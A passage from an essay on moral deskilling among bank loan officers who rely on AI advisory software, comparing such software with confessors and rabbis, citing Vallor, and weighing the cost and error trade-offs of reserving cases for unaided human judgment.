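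A bank with 40 new officers could test for moral deskilling directly. It could randomly assign half of them to work with the software for a year and half to work without it, then have both groups assess the same files without the software. Examiners could check whether officers noticed a morally important fact in the papers, such as a van that the applicant needs to keep her job, whether they treated two applicants alike when only the surname differed, and whether they changed their minds when a relevant fact changed. Examiners could do this without agreeing on the right answer to every hard case. If the officers who had used the software did worse, that would be much better evidence of moral deskilling than findings about missed polyps.

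### Confessors, rabbis and manuals

Religious people have long taken advice on how to act. Catholics ask confessors, and observant Jews ask rabbis to rule on difficult cases and then follow the ruling. For centuries, priests also used manuals that sorted moral problems by type and gave answers. If such advice didn't weaken believers' judgment, advice from AI may not either.

The effect of advice on moral judgment depends partly on whether the adviser also teaches, as a good one does. A confessor can ask a man why he lied to his wife and what he was afraid of, which may help him notice when he is about to lie again. Vallor argues that people learning to be virtuous need a virtuous person to imitate. She doubts that machines can fill this role, because they respond too fast and their processing is too unlike human thought.

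The amount of advice also matters. Jonas receives 600 recommendations in two and a half days, while someone who goes to confession every month would take 50 years to go 600 times.

The most important difference between a rabbi and advisory software is that a rabbi gets better at ruling on other people's questions by doing it, and he can train a successor. His community therefore keeps the skill even if most of its members seldom use it. When a bank uses software in that role, nobody at the bank gets the practice. Religious writers can accept that many people will rely on a few wise ones, as long as some people are still learning to make wise judgments.

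The objection does show that the danger isn't new. A woman who obeyed her confessor in everything might be as dependent as Lena, and a priest who looked up every answer in a manual might have learned little from his cases. Vallor concedes that armies can also deskill soldiers with legalistic templates and decision trees. And some people have no wise adviser. For a teenager whose only confidant is a cruel older brother, even a mediocre chatbot might be an improvement.

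### Software that asks questions

The other objection is that AI could strengthen judgment if people designed it to. The dicasteries grant that some systems help people develop critical thinking, and that AI can be valuable within an existing relationship between teacher and student. Brian Patrick Green suggests that AI could train people's moral attention by filtering out distractions and highlighting ethical issues, as long as it doesn't decide for them. Vallor hopes for systems that show soldiers morally important features of a battlefield, or how their habits compare with standards of honour and restraint.

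Leo similarly accepts that well-made systems may help people hear their own consciences. He does so in paragraph 198 of the encyclical, where he also rules out leaving lethal decisions to machines. For example, before an officer approves a strike, a system could prompt him to say who else is likely to be in the house and how he knows. He would have no verdict to defer to, but answering could still become a formality, especially if he had only 20 seconds.

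After Jonas has decided a case, the software could report on his own record. It might show that he refused seven of the last ten couriers but only two of ten teachers with similar debts and incomes. This would give him some of the feedback that lending normally lacks, and he would have to work out for himself whether he had a good reason for the difference. But the report's designer would still choose which comparisons he sees, so Jonas might learn to treat couriers fairly without ever considering how he treats widows.

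The Norwegian results are a warning that people who do better with a tool haven't necessarily learned from it. The editorial on the Japanese study recommends structured feedback or targeted teaching for weaker doctors, since the software alone may not improve them.

Vallor prefers to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to preserve plenty of practice elsewhere. Marta's bank could preserve practice by setting aside 24 of its 240 daily applications for Jonas and Lena to decide without the software. At ten minutes each, these would take four hours, or half of one officer's day. That would cost about €136 a day, or 57 cents per application across all 240.

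This might also harm the applicants. If the software gets 10% of cases wrong and a trainee like Lena gets 15% wrong, giving her all 24 files each day would mean about six more mistakes in a five-day week, unless Jonas caught them. Hospitals make a similar trade-off when they let a trainee surgeon operate under supervision, and they can justify it because future patients will need surgeons. The bank can justify letting Lena practise on applicants like Marta only if future borrowers will need loan officers who can judge.
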